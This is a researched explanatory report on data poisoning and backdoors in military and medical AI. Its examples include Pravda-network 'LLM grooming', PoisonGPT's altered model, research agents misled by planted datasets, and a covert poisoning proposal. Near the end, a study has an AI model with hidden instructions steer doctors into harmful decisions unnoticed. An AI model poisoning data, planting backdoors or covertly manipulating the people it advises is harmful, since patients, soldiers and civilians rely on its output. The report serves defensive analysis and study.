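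ETN, a Finnish electronics news site, reports that FOI researchers studied three ways to sabotage machine-learning systems, including poisoning their training data and extracting secret information from language models. In the poisoning test, they altered training pictures so that a model classified some tanks as cars. The attack worked because the saboteur knew roughly what kind of model the victim would use, and large collections of training pictures are freely available online. ETN gives no success rate. The researchers saw few signs that anyone was using the attacks they studied, but feared that this would change as AI spread.

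*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), analyzes a fictional case in which American forces use cameras, radar and intercepted signals to look for a valuable enemy asset. The enemy alters the asset's appearance so that AI will miss it. The report's main conclusion is that such attacks are hard to design and that cheaper methods often work better. These are evasion attacks, so the conclusion doesn't show that poisoning is hard.

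In RAND's own laboratory test with everyday pictures, attackers with full knowledge of a simple model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and attackers who had neither its training data nor its design cut it to 18%. But they changed the pictures digitally. A real enemy would have to paint or cover the asset itself, or break into the American network, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder in the network could also do more destructive things.

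Some of this reasoning also applies to poisoning, since a backdoor needs a physical trigger if the attacker cannot reach the sensor's data. But a model trained to classify one type of tank as a car will make that mistake even if the tank has not been painted. The argument about intruders is also weaker for poisoning, because the force itself can download poisoned pictures from a public collection. Zhang and colleagues say that once a force detects an evasion attack, updating the model against that example is often trivial. To repair a poisoned model, the force may first have to find the false data.

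RAND's advice to combine several types of sensor is useful against both. Suppose a backdoor makes a camera model miss a marked launcher half the time, while the radar and signals models each miss it 20% of the time for ordinary reasons. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%

Without the backdoor, if the camera model also missed 20%, the risk would be 0.8%. The backdoor more than doubles the risk but leaves it low. The calculation does not hold if the models share a fault, for example because they were all trained on the same corrupted labels.

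*Poison in the Well* warned about corrupted data and models, and its author, Andrew Lohn, also co-wrote the RAND report. One can consistently think that stickers on tanks are an overrated threat and that data tampering deserves more attention.

Other assessments put more weight on ordinary computer security. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that someone with access to a system can often attack its AI more easily by conventional hacking than by mathematical methods. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. It also recommends that testers attack the AI component itself. Cyber defence would stop an intruder from editing a training archive but gives little protection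 against a poisoned file that staff import in good faith.

### What SABER will test

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the SABER programme because little of this research has left the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations took place where researchers fully controlled the data. DARPA's *SABER* page lists poisoning, evasion with physical patches and model theft among the known theoretical risks. It concludes that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

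SABER is meant to create a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will work on self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The team must consider the effects of an attack on several sensors, because a vehicle whose camera is fooled may still detect an obstacle with its lidar.

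The team will receive different amounts of information about the systems in different tests. This could help settle how much an attacker has to know, which laboratory studies usually leave open. DARPA also said a group specialising in cyberattacks could compete for a place, so the programme is not limited to people who design patches.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month planning stage, then a nine-month stage with four exercises. The exercises will establish baseline measurements for attackers and defenders and repeatedly test uncrewed ground vehicles. Poisoning is harder to fit into such exercises than evasion. A red team can test evasion by holding a patch in front of a finished vehicle, but to test poisoning it must corrupt the data before the developers train the model, or persuade them to train a second model.

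Public news from 2026 covers contracts but no test results yet. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported a $3.9 million award to the arms manufacturer BAE Systems (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the planned stages began with these awards, the first set of exercises would end in 2027.

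### What public data cannot show

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that American forces have used the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools. It warns that this reliance on data makes corrupting the data a possible military strategy. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of such systems, repeat their acceptance tests or read a full list of their failures.

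Secrecy makes it hard to say whether the experiments exaggerate the danger. Researchers usually give the attacker direct control over part of the training data, but a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get that control. Researchers can also measure the attack's effect, which an outsider usually cannot. However, a fielded system may combine several inherited models and data feeds, and each gives attackers another way in that a laboratory test of a single classifier does not cover.

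Armed forces have good reasons to keep AI failures secret. An enemy who learned that a drone's software often misses a certain launcher would know which launcher to use. But this secrecy also prevents independent researchers from finding out whether the software misses the launcher because it was rare in the training data or because someone changed its labels.

Some failures leave no record even inside the force. An analyst who checks the picture can log an error when a model detects a tank that isn't there, but there may be nothing to log when the model misses a real tank in footage that nobody else watches. A hospital patient with a missed tumour will eventually fall ill and return, whereas an enemy vehicle may drive away undetected.

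A lack of public cases therefore says very little about how common poisoning is. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that someone has poisoned a certain type of military system, and thinks the public would hear of a real case only 5% of the time. After hearing nothing, the analyst should believe it with a probability of:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 19%

The starting figure of 20% is invented, and the public evidence gives little help in choosing a better one.

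## Has it happened, and who would do it?

No confirmed case of poisoning in a working medical or military AI system appears to be public. People have manipulated a public chatbot, broadcast false positions for warships, and filled the web with propaganda that AI systems may take in. Researchers disagree about how much that propaganda has changed the systems' answers.

### Tay, PoisonGPT and the phantom warships

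In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Some users deliberately manipulated it, and within a day it was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages. Microsoft took it offline. Hershkovitz lists this among the main real-world poisoning cases, but Tay is a weaker example than its fame suggests, because some of the worst messages came from a feature that made it repeat whatever a user typed, which involves no learning.

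In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French AI security company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but answered other questions normally. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. Mithril changed the model's parameters directly and used no false training data. The demonstration exposed a weakness in how people download models, but it was not an attack, and Mithril disclosed what it had done.

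Ship-tracking data has included false warship positions, but no public evidence shows that an AI model learned from them or gave a wrong output because of them. In June 2021, public ship-tracking sites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, who analysed tracking data for the conservation group SkyTruth, found similar false tracks for dozens of other warships and checked some of them against satellite pictures. This false operational data could have misled a person or a program that trusted it.

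### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts 150 sites and says they copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own articles. The network relies heavily on machine translation and has targeted more than eighty countries and regions, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

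In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be written more for chatbots than for people. Researchers call this "LLM (large language model) grooming". The motive is inferred from the huge volume of text and the way the sites work, but most researchers who have studied the network find the inference convincing.

Some of the material has reached a common source of training data. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive holds roughly two billion pages, so even if all the articles were in a single release, their share would be:

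40,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.002%

That is 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. But Pravda articles carry no trigger, so honest articles can counteract them. The Pravda articles should have the most influence on topics that hardly anyone else writes about.

DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned such material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. That article came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, not from Pravda. Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so the test could not show whether they had any effect.

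Even a page in Common Crawl's archive may never be used to train a model. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta filters its data before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* describes a stricter filter that removes sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. A model can also recite an article without accepting its claims. Llama continued the RT text because the test asked for a continuation, and it might have answered a direct question about the laboratories correctly.

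### How often do chatbots repeat it?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. The percentage alone cannot show where a chatbot got a claim, because NewsGuard tested finished products and many chatbots can search the web. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) nevertheless presented the result as proof that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

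*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reached a much lower figure. Its team put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times each in Britain and in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to the network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the link to support the claim. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to call it disinformation.

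How often the answers linked to Pravda depended strongly on the question. Three questions concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard, and 14 of the 160 answers to them linked to Pravda (9%). The last five matched details found only in Pravda stories, and 20 of the 160 answers to them linked to Pravda (12.5%). The team explains this pattern by "data voids", topics on which few reliable sources exist, so a search returns whatever other sources there are.

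Later audits disagree just as widely. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises, in Ukrainian, a study of 3,000 answers from five models by the British think tank Demos. The questions were about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outlet founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. The Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites, chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), and got the highest figures of all. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence collected answers about the 2026 Latvian election.

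| Audit | What the researchers asked about | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims spread by Pravda | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | False claims, some famous and some obscure | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | Answers that supported the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Contested topics with little other coverage | Answers that repeated contested or false claims | 70% and 71% (two models) |
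| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | Answers that cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, attribute the alarming figures mainly to small samples of models and questions. In their larger study, leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, and least often in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

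High and low figures can both be right, because the audits asked different questions. Suppose 2% of users' questions fall into a data void, and a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of its answers to those questions but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be:

0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2.4%

The 2% and 1% are invented, but the example shows why an average can be reassuring for the public but misleading for an intelligence service. An intelligence analyst might ask a chatbot every day about places that few other people ask about, such as a laboratory in a small Armenian town.

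### Training, retrieval or a lack of other sources?

Most of the evidence points to retrieval. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants and found that citations of hostile-state sources did not increase as the election approached. They concluded that the gap between languages came mainly from how the assistants search. Someone who asks in Russian gets more Russian sources, and more of those belong to the Russian state.

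*LLMs grooming or data voids?* also found little sign of grooming, but its test was better at detecting retrieval than training. A link to a Pravda site shows that the chatbot found the site in a search, whereas a model that had absorbed a false claim in training could repeat it without a link. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot, so openly cited Pravda pages do not explain most of Gemini's errors.

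Training affects how models respond to propaganda, sometimes in unexpected ways. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested openly available models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The mix of text and languages in training seemed to matter more than the model's intended users. The study does not show that anyone planted text in the training data.

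An influence operation can also exploit a data void by publishing its own articles on a topic that reliable media ignore. Both GDI and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* accept that voids can be artificial. Lawfare distinguishes this tactic from false stories that spread so widely among human readers that chatbots pick them up by accident. If the operation intended AI systems to find its articles, the tactic was poisoning in the wider sense that includes the material a system consults. The Pravda network probably qualifies, though no one has shown that it changed any model's parameters.

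If retrieval is the main route, operators can block the network's sites. However, *SWARM* (2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites.

### Claims about hospitals and armed forces

None of the four "real-world" cases in Hershkovitz's survey involves a medical or military system in service. The cases are Tay, the Pravda network, the warfarin experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, and the study by Carlini and colleagues showing that poisoning web data was feasible.

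Owl Cyber Defense claims that in 2023 attackers altered the training data of a defence contractor's threat-detection system, and that the resulting gaps in surveillance went unnoticed for weeks. It doesn't name the contractor, give a source or explain how anyone discovered the attack. The story opens an article promoting equipment the company sells to filter data as it moves between secure networks. The story may be true, but there is no way to check it, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

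Other claims have been exaggerated as they were repeated. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* appears to rest on a proposal by a single Army lawyer. In a Breaking Defense opinion article, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, the analyst Mark Ginsberg writes that the UK AI Security Institute found evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models. But the experiment he describes is by Souly and colleagues, who added the poisoned documents to the training data of models they trained themselves. Ginsberg is more careful about the Pentagon's own systems, writing that it is "unclear" whether they have encountered the problem.

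Break-ins are better documented than data poisoning. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, December 2026) covers a reported breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. Intruders who can copy files cannot necessarily change them, and there is no public report of anyone altering data there.

Official statements don't settle the matter either. In 2024 Jennifer Swanson said she did not think the Army's data was poisoned, but this was an opinion, not the result of a test. According to Breaking Defense, she also asked in the same talk, "How do you know that your data has not been poisoned?" and said she hoped work under way would give some answers within a year or two. The Pentagon has since adopted more commercial language models. In August 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI service, according to *The Pentagon's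 AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion article. Both may handle sensitive but unclassified information.

### Who has the motive and the access?

States have the strongest military motive and the most patience. They can recruit people inside a laboratory or supplier, and they don't need to make a profit. Their main difficulty is that they may not know whether a planted fault survived, and commanders are unlikely to plan a battle around a weapon they cannot test. Propaganda planted in a public chatbot is easier to check, since anyone can ask the chatbot a question and see whether the answer has changed.

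China presents itself as a possible victim. In August 2025 its Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, publicly warned that poisoned data could endanger finance, public safety and health care. It said that false text making up 0.001% of a model's training data raised harmful output by 7.2%. That figure seems to come from the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues, in which about 7% was the total share of harmful answers, not the increase. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of Chinese-language journals by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, found that many Chinese military specialists doubted whether their forces had good enough data and whether their AI systems could withstand attack. These sources show that China takes the threat seriously, but they do not show whether it is preparing attacks of its own.

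Insiders have the best access. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Press accounts describe tampering with the training process more than with the data, so the sabotage was similar to data poisoning. The case also shows that a junior employee with a grievance can do what might take a foreign intelligence service years to arrange. In hospitals, money is probably a more common motive than grievance, as in billing fraud.

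Outside criminals have less reason to poison a model. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files can demand payment the same day, but a gang that poisons a model would first have to reveal the attack and persuade the hospital that it was real. Poisoning is better suited to fraud, because someone who wants an insurer's model to approve false claims benefits for as long as nobody notices.

Companies might poison data to protect a product. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) starts from a late-1960s internal memo at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which included the line "Doubt is our product". Tobacco firms had to pay scientists and ghostwriters to create that doubt. Gyevnár and colleagues ask whether a company could now get the same result by uploading one altered data set for other people's AI research agents to find.

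The team altered existing data sets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and stored them privately, where only the agents under test could find them. Three leading agents then researched the topics in 450 runs and retrieved an altered data set in 84% of them. The final write-up presented the false finding with no warning in 49.6%, and the agent noticed the manipulation in only 6%. Some agents criticised the genuine data and trusted the altered version. When the team made the agents check each data set's origin first, no run ended with an unqualified false finding.

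None of the topics was medical, and Gyevnár and colleagues describe the attack as "so far unobserved". But a drug maker facing reports of a side effect would have much the same motive as the tobacco companies. Hospitals and regulators also increasingly use AI to review evidence.

### Should the United States poison its rivals' AI?

Aaron Conti, a major and lawyer in the US Army, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the data its adversaries use to train military AI. The article appeared in *Articles of War*, a law-of-war blog at the US Military Academy at West Point. Conti writes that China and Russia increasingly use AI for reconnaissance and targeting. If the United States poisoned their training data before a war, their drones might misidentify American vehicles. He thinks an attack would cost little and that the victim would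 have to spend a great deal to find and repair the damage. An enemy that lost confidence in its AI might also go back to having people make the decisions, which is slower.

Under American law the president would have to approve such an operation as a covert action and notify Congress. Conti prefers recruited insiders to hackers, although he calls using a compromised engineer the most difficult and riskiest method. He claims only a modest effect, writing that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification".

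Before his article appeared, *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023) had examined operations on data that could slow China's AI development. In a related post, Corn and Jensen cite Cold War sabotage as a precedent, including doctored software that the United States reportedly let the Soviet Union acquire in the early 1980s. They link the software to a major pipeline disaster, though some historians doubt that it caused an explosion, or that one happened at all.

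Two of Conti's aims conflict. A covert operation works only while the enemy trusts the poisoned system, but he also wants the enemy to lose that trust. Once the enemy suspects sabotage, it will look for the culprit. He acknowledges that rivals could retaliate, and that the United States is especially exposed because its forces depend on open, commercial and foreign data.

The effects may also be hard to confine to military targets. Conti wants poisoned models to fail only in clearly defined military situations. But in an experiment by Liezenga and colleagues, false labels meant to create a backdoor also made detectors report civilian cars as military trucks when no trigger was present. A targeting system with that fault could kill the people in the cars. Conti recognises that an enemy might then blame the United States, but the recommended response, careful targeting and a plan for shaping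 public opinion, would do more to protect the country's reputation than to protect civilians.

Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, objects in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026) that corrupted data "rarely stays confined to a single military system". Civilian and military users share and reuse data sets, so the damage can reach hospitals and aid agencies, and it may be impossible to remove all the corrupted data. Contaminating fuel to stop an armoured vehicle does not spread damage in this way. Bresnick and Probasco likewise warn that data corruption as a military strategy could profoundly affect civilians' use of data. They mention reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Poisoning a commercial model to mislead Iran would also mislead the model's other customers, including American hospitals and perhaps American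 forces.

Poisoning could also lead to escalation. Conti describes it as a modern form of "preparation of the environment", a military term for secret work that makes a later operation easier. A government that found a planted fault in its missile-warning software would probably see it as preparation for a coming attack. Because the government could not be sure it had found every fault, it might be more willing to strike first.

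### Medical services and the law of war

In wartime, the law protects medical systems fairly clearly. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires all sides to respect and protect military medical units, and the Fourth extends protection to civilian hospitals. A hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, but normally only after a warning. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding expert study of cyber law, applies the same duty to medical computers and data. Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an "object" that the rules on attacks protect. This matters less for hospitals because the duty to respect them covers more than attacks. Deliberately poisoning an army's triage model would almost certainly violate that duty.

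A model that serves both medicine and combat is a harder case, such as one that forecasts supplies of both blood and ammunition. An attacker could argue that the ammunition forecasts made the model a military target, but would still have to weigh the expected harm to patients and take precautions to reduce it.

The law of war mostly does not apply in peacetime, when poisoning is most useful. Conti proposes following its principles anyway, as a matter of policy. White considers the gap more serious, because an injury that poisoning causes later does not bring the poisoning itself under the law of war, and human rights law deals poorly with secret operations abroad.

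White suggests using the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 under which principles of humanity protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. A government would then have to ask whether it could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the affected system was, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Poisoning medical data would foreseeably harm civilians, affect an essential system, and be hard to undo. But White concedes that most lawyers treat the clause as part of the law of armed conflict, so on their reading it would not apply before the war either.

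## How would poisoning reduce readiness?

Nobody has publicly documented a force that became less ready because someone poisoned its AI. The concern is based on scenarios, calculations and experiments on how people respond to bad advice. Poisoning could make unfit troops or faulty equipment look ready, send supplies to the wrong place, or leave a fault that appears only in a crisis. It could also make people stop trusting a system that still mostly works.

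### Unfit soldiers on the ready list

In a hypothetical unit of 1,000 soldiers, 100 are medically unfit to deploy. A model reads the soldiers' records and clears everyone it classes as fit. A sound model wrongly clears 5 of the unfit soldiers, while a poisoned one wrongly clears 30. Neither makes any other errors.

| | Sound model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit soldiers it finds | 95 | 70 |
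| Unfit soldiers it clears | 5 | 30 |
| All soldiers it clears | 905 | 930 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 97.0% |

Accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points, but the unit would deploy 30 unfit soldiers instead of five. The unit would also look healthier, with 93% of its soldiers cleared instead of 90.5%. If 120 soldiers were unfit and the models missed the same proportions, 5% and 30%, the sound model would clear 88.6% of the unit, which is below the Department of Defense's 90% goal. The poisoned model would clear 91.6%, so the commander would have no reason to ask for more doctors.

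The harm to readiness depends on which conditions the poisoned model misses. Thirty soldiers with bad teeth would be a nuisance, while thirty with undiagnosed heart disease could die or need evacuation. A model that wrongly classed fit soldiers as unfit would also leave the unit with fewer available soldiers, but those soldiers could dispute the classification.

Equipment could fail in the same way. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article by a US Army Reserve captain, warns that a poisoned inspection model could pass defective components. Hershkovitz describes the same risk for factories that make weapons and aircraft parts. Neither gives an actual case. Crews would soon discover many such defects, such as a bad starter in a truck. The danger is greater for parts that nobody uses until an emergency, such as missile motors and ejection seats.

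### Supplies in the wrong place

Hershkovitz expects errors in poisoned supply and maintenance forecasts to look like natural drift. They could also cancel out in the totals. Suppose, again hypothetically, that one field hospital will need 120 units of blood and another will need 80. A poisoned forecast reverses the two figures:

Forecast total: 80 + 120 = 200

Actual total: 120 + 80 = 200

Comparing the totals would reveal no error, but the first hospital would be 40 units of blood short and the second would have 40 extra. Moving the blood takes time and transport, and wounded patients may die waiting for it. The same could happen with surgeons, antibiotics or spare rotor blades.

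Forecasts are also harder to check than image identifications. In the US Army War College study *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) points out that when a model identifies a tank, people can check the sensor data to see whether it is right, but they cannot know in advance whether a plan will work. Even afterwards, they may not be able to tell whether the plan was a good one, since a failed plan may still have been the best available. If a poisoned forecast left a hospital without blood, its staff might reasonably blame the enemy for attacking in an unexpected place.

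### Faults that wait for a crisis

A backdoor's trigger may be something that rarely occurs in peacetime. Hershkovitz gives the examples of wartime radio interference and conditions that arise only when a force mobilises. Exercises, like ordinary tests, would miss such a fault because the trigger would be absent, so the force could earn good readiness scores every year and still fail when called on.

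A fault in maintenance software is worse when every brigade has it. A single affected brigade can borrow mechanics and parts from its neighbours, but if every brigade uses the same poisoned model, they all need help at once.

States have timed cyberattacks to support military operations. In October 2022 Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, tripped circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid during a mass missile strike. Small Wars Journal recounts the attack and argues that data poisoning works "identically". This overstates the similarity, because Sandworm had access to the control system and could act when it chose, while a poisoner has to plant a fault in advance and hope that it survives.

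That could be a long wait. Suppose each year's update has a 30% chance of removing the fault. The chance that it remains after three years is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34, or 34%

The 30% figure is invented. An attacker might plant several faults without counting on any of them to work. For the defender, even a one-in-three chance of a failure across the whole force would be serious.

### When users stop trusting the system

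Hershkovitz argues that suspicion alone can do damage, because leaders may slow their decisions, overrule the software or abandon it. In the hypothetical unit, suppose staff suspect a fault but cannot tell which soldiers it affects. They have to recheck everyone, at 30 minutes each:

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 hours

Ten clinicians working ten hours a day would need five days, during which they would treat no patients. If staff could trace the fault to 150 soldiers whose records came from one clinic, the work would take 75 clinician-hours instead of 500. Much of the lost time therefore comes from not knowing where the fault is.

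A Defense Health Agency prototype gives some idea of how much time is at stake. It drafts the medical waivers that US Air Force pilots need before flying again after certain illnesses or injuries. A waiver commonly takes a doctor between 30 minutes and several days, and the prototype took less than 30 seconds. The team built it at a weeklong competition and used synthetic records, so a working system might save less time.

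Forces in combat already depend on AI for speed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew that lost the system might learn of a missile battery only after flying over it.

Going back to the old method may also be impossible at short notice. Pfaff cites a report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using AI, could run its fire support with 20 people, while the same work took significantly more people during the Iraq War. If the software became unusable, those 20 people could not do the work by hand at the old speed.

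An enemy might trigger the same 500 hours of checking without poisoning anything, by plausibly claiming to have corrupted a model. There is no public case of this. A force with good records of its data could dismiss such a claim more quickly.

Some of the lost speed may matter less than it seems. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The United States hit about 13,000 targets in roughly the first month of the war but did not get the decisive result it wanted. By that argument, slower targeting might have done little harm, though it would be hard to say the same of slower missile warnings.

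### How civilian faults reach the military

Poisoned AI in civilian hospitals can reduce a force's medical readiness. Many reserve doctors and nurses work in these hospitals in peacetime, and many American troops see civilian doctors through the military's health insurance. In a large war, civilian hospitals would also take some of the wounded. If a poisoned scheduling or triage model had already disrupted those hospitals, they would have fewer beds to offer and less reason to release their reservists.

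The two sectors also share suppliers and records. The Military Health System has one electronic record for service members, veterans and families, and its leaders call partnerships with private organisations essential for developing, testing and expanding digital tools. On the civilian side, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes how Epic, the market-leading supplier of electronic health records, has built AI into its software to draft notes, answer patients and plan hospital stays. If a vendor sold one corrupted model to both sectors, both would have the same fault, and neither could count on the other as a backup.

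Poisoning disease surveillance could also reduce readiness. Some systems look for outbreaks in social media posts and web searches, which outsiders can manipulate. Hershkovitz distinguishes false alarms ("cry wolf") from hidden outbreaks ("hide the wolf"). A false alarm could keep healthy troops in quarantine and use up vaccines. A hidden outbreak could spread through a barracks or a ship before anyone reacted. In 2020, COVID-19 infected more than 1,200 of the roughly 4,800 people aboard the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and kept the ship in Guam for about two months. No AI failure caused that outbreak, and nobody has shown that poisoning has hidden a real one.

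### Minab: bad data without an attacker

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and do not mention poisoning.

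The site had once been a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, so the correction never reached commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials, for the sake of "expediency", also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

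Some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System, their AI-enabled targeting software, to flag outdated information, according to American press reports relayed by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Its maker, Palantir, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than the software. The two explanations are compatible, because expecting software to catch errors it doesn't check for is a human mistake.

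Minab was a targeting failure and is not evidence of how common poisoning is. But a false record does the same harm whether someone planted it or forgot to update it. The main difference is that an attacker can choose which record to falsify.

### When does human review fail?

Skeptics point out that a doctor or officer normally makes the final decision, and some evidence suggests that expertise helps. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that explained its reasoning. Wrong explanations misled people with clinical training much less than those without it, but still had some effect on them.

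*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a less reassuring experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

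A real product would probably make fewer mistakes than 12 in 40. However, the design resembles targeted poisoning in that the advice was reliable until the readers had learned to trust it. A poisoned model that is right about almost everything would earn trust in the same way.

The strongest evidence comes from Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They gave 225 doctors from 42 countries anonymised cases in neurocritical care, the doctors' own field. Each doctor worked with the same AI model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to support the correct decisions and the other to steer the doctor towards harmful ones. The results were:

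| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Doctors who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 doctors who made harmful decisions with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two doctors suspected systematic manipulation. Clinical experience did not clearly protect doctors, which seems to conflict with the skin-diagnosis study. One likely reason is that the hostile AI could adapt its arguments during the conversation to mislead the doctors, while the skin tool was just wrong some of the time. Another is that the trial included only specialists, so it compared experts with other experts.

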